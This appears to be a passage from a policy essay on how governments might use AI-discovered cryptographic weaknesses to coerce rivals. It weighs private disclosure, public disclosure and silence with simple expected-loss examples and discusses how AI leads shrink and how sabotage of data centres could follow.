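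A leader might also try to remove doubt about their will to act by claiming that an AI system would retaliate automatically, much as Khrushchev said that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". That claim would contradict an understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). While that understanding holds, the rival has to judge what a person would decide.

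### Companies and shrinking leads

Truman's government owned the atomic bomb, but private companies built the AI models at issue in 2026, and the American government learned of the cryptographic discoveries because the companies reported them. VandeHei writes that the companies secure and police themselves, though he also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and has occasionally slowed them. A rival that receives a threat based on a company's model must therefore judge whether the government can use that model.

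If the rival thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the company would refuse, or that the law would stop the government from compelling it, the combined chance in the private case falls from 0.43 to about 0.38, and the rival resists. It might infer such a chance from what the companies have announced. Anthropic and OpenAI said in December that they were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards protect the public, but a rival could read them as a sign that the companies would resist using their models as weapons. An intelligence agency may also have its own tools that the rival doesn't know about.

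Companies can also undo a government's secrecy by publishing, since they have customers to warn and scientific reputations to build. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the HAWK and AES attacks openly in July. By December the company was withholding its methods after consulting the government. The difference is understandable, since the July results did not affect any systems in use. But the rival can learn a good deal about what American models can do from publications like the July one before any envoy speaks to it.

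The sender's threat also weakens over time. Suppose repairs and the rival's own progress reduce the chance that the model still gives an advantage by a tenth each month. After one month the rival puts that chance at 0.86, and the private demand no longer works. The fully public demand also fails then, because 0.86 times 0.80 is just below 0.7. If the rival had initially put the sender's willingness at 0.6 instead of 0.45, it would keep yielding to the private demand for about three months. A compellent threat based on an AI lead therefore needs an early deadline, which leaves less time for the quiet bargaining that makes private threats attractive.

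There is some evidence that leads of this kind are short. Two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography at about the same time, which suggests that a capable laboratory elsewhere could find them too. The companies said in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A rival can also catch up by copying. According to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the United States has accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, and China has dismissed the accusation. And if intelligence officials were right to worry that China might steal the cryptographic work, a message confirming that it exists would show Beijing's spies what to look for.

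A government with an AI advantage cannot easily observe how its lead is shrinking. If it discloses the advantage, it may be telling its rival something the rival already knows, as Truman did with Stalin at Potsdam, or describing a lead that has disappeared.

### When proof provokes an attack

Stronger proof of an AI advantage gives a rival more reason to act before the advantage grows. Suppose a rival would lose 80 if the sender's lead became decisive. It can wait, or it can sabotage the sender's data centres, which would prevent the lead half the time and lose it 20 to retaliation either way. If it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is 0.3, its expected loss is 24 from waiting and 32 from sabotage, so it waits. If a convincing demonstration raises its estimate to 0.95, the expected losses become 76 from waiting and 58 from sabotage, so sabotage is now the better choice.

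The rival's remaining option is to give in. If it would lose 40 by meeting the demand, as in the example based on Kurizaki's model, giving in is its best choice as long as the sender then leaves it alone. If it expects a second demand of the same size, giving in means losing 80, and sabotage becomes its best choice. Schelling's point about assurance matters especially here, because a sender with an AI model that can find flaws in any network can use it to back one demand after another, and can't prove that it will stop.

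Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This is a prediction, and no state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme for this reason. But fear of American missiles led Moscow to shorten its launch times, and a government told in private that a rival can disable its command network could react the same way, even if the rival meant only to deter it.

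A government can reduce the danger by limiting what it discloses. It might show that it can reach a rival's commercial networks and say nothing about the systems that control the rival's nuclear weapons. The rival might find the omission reassuring, or it might conclude that the government can reach those systems too and prefers not to say so.

### Private disclosure, public disclosure or silence

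Private disclosure is most likely to work when the sender wants something small that the rival can do unseen. Suppose a government wants a rival to stop one campaign of intrusions into its hospitals. It shows the rival, through a trusted envoy, that it could do the same to the rival's hospitals, and asks only that the campaign stop. The rival can stop without citizens on either side noticing, and can restart if the sender breaks its word. The Berlin documents weakly support using this channel, since private statements there had slightly more effect than public ones.

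Persuading a rival to halt its own AI programme would be much harder, because the rival could hardly hide the idle data centres and would lose its means of catching up. Zhou's warning and Nixon's ultimatum both failed, so a demand this large would probably need an offer alongside it, such as limits on the sender's own programme that the rival could verify through inspections.

A public announcement makes sense when the sender's citizens share the danger. A flaw that a model finds in a rival's software may also exist in the sender's hospitals and banks, because both countries often run the same programs. A government that told only the rival would be giving an adversary knowledge that it withheld from its own citizens. In December the American agencies warned the public and urged the operators of American infrastructure to upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems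 forward to the first half of 2027. To protect people at home, the agencies had to let every other government know that it should upgrade too.

Public disclosure also suits a government that wants to influence several rivals, or reassure its allies, without making a specific demand. It can let companies publish results on systems that nobody uses, as Anthropic did with HAWK. Outside experts can then check the results without the government having to reveal which systems in use it could attack.

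Saying nothing preserves the most intelligence. A government that can read a rival's messages or enter its networks unnoticed may gain more from another six months of access than from one concession. If the rival is very likely to resist, a warning would mainly help it prepare, as in Trager's example of the Iraqi reactor. Saying nothing also avoids revealing that a particular kind of attack is possible. But the government gives up any chance of a peaceful concession, and it still loses the advantage if the rival finds and repairs the same flaws.

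Some deterrence may come without any message. Chen named American models as a danger to Chinese infrastructure although no government had publicly threatened to use them. If his article reflects what China's leaders believe, they already think it fairly likely that the United States has the capability. They would then learn from a private disclosure which of their systems were exposed, but little about whether an American president would attack.
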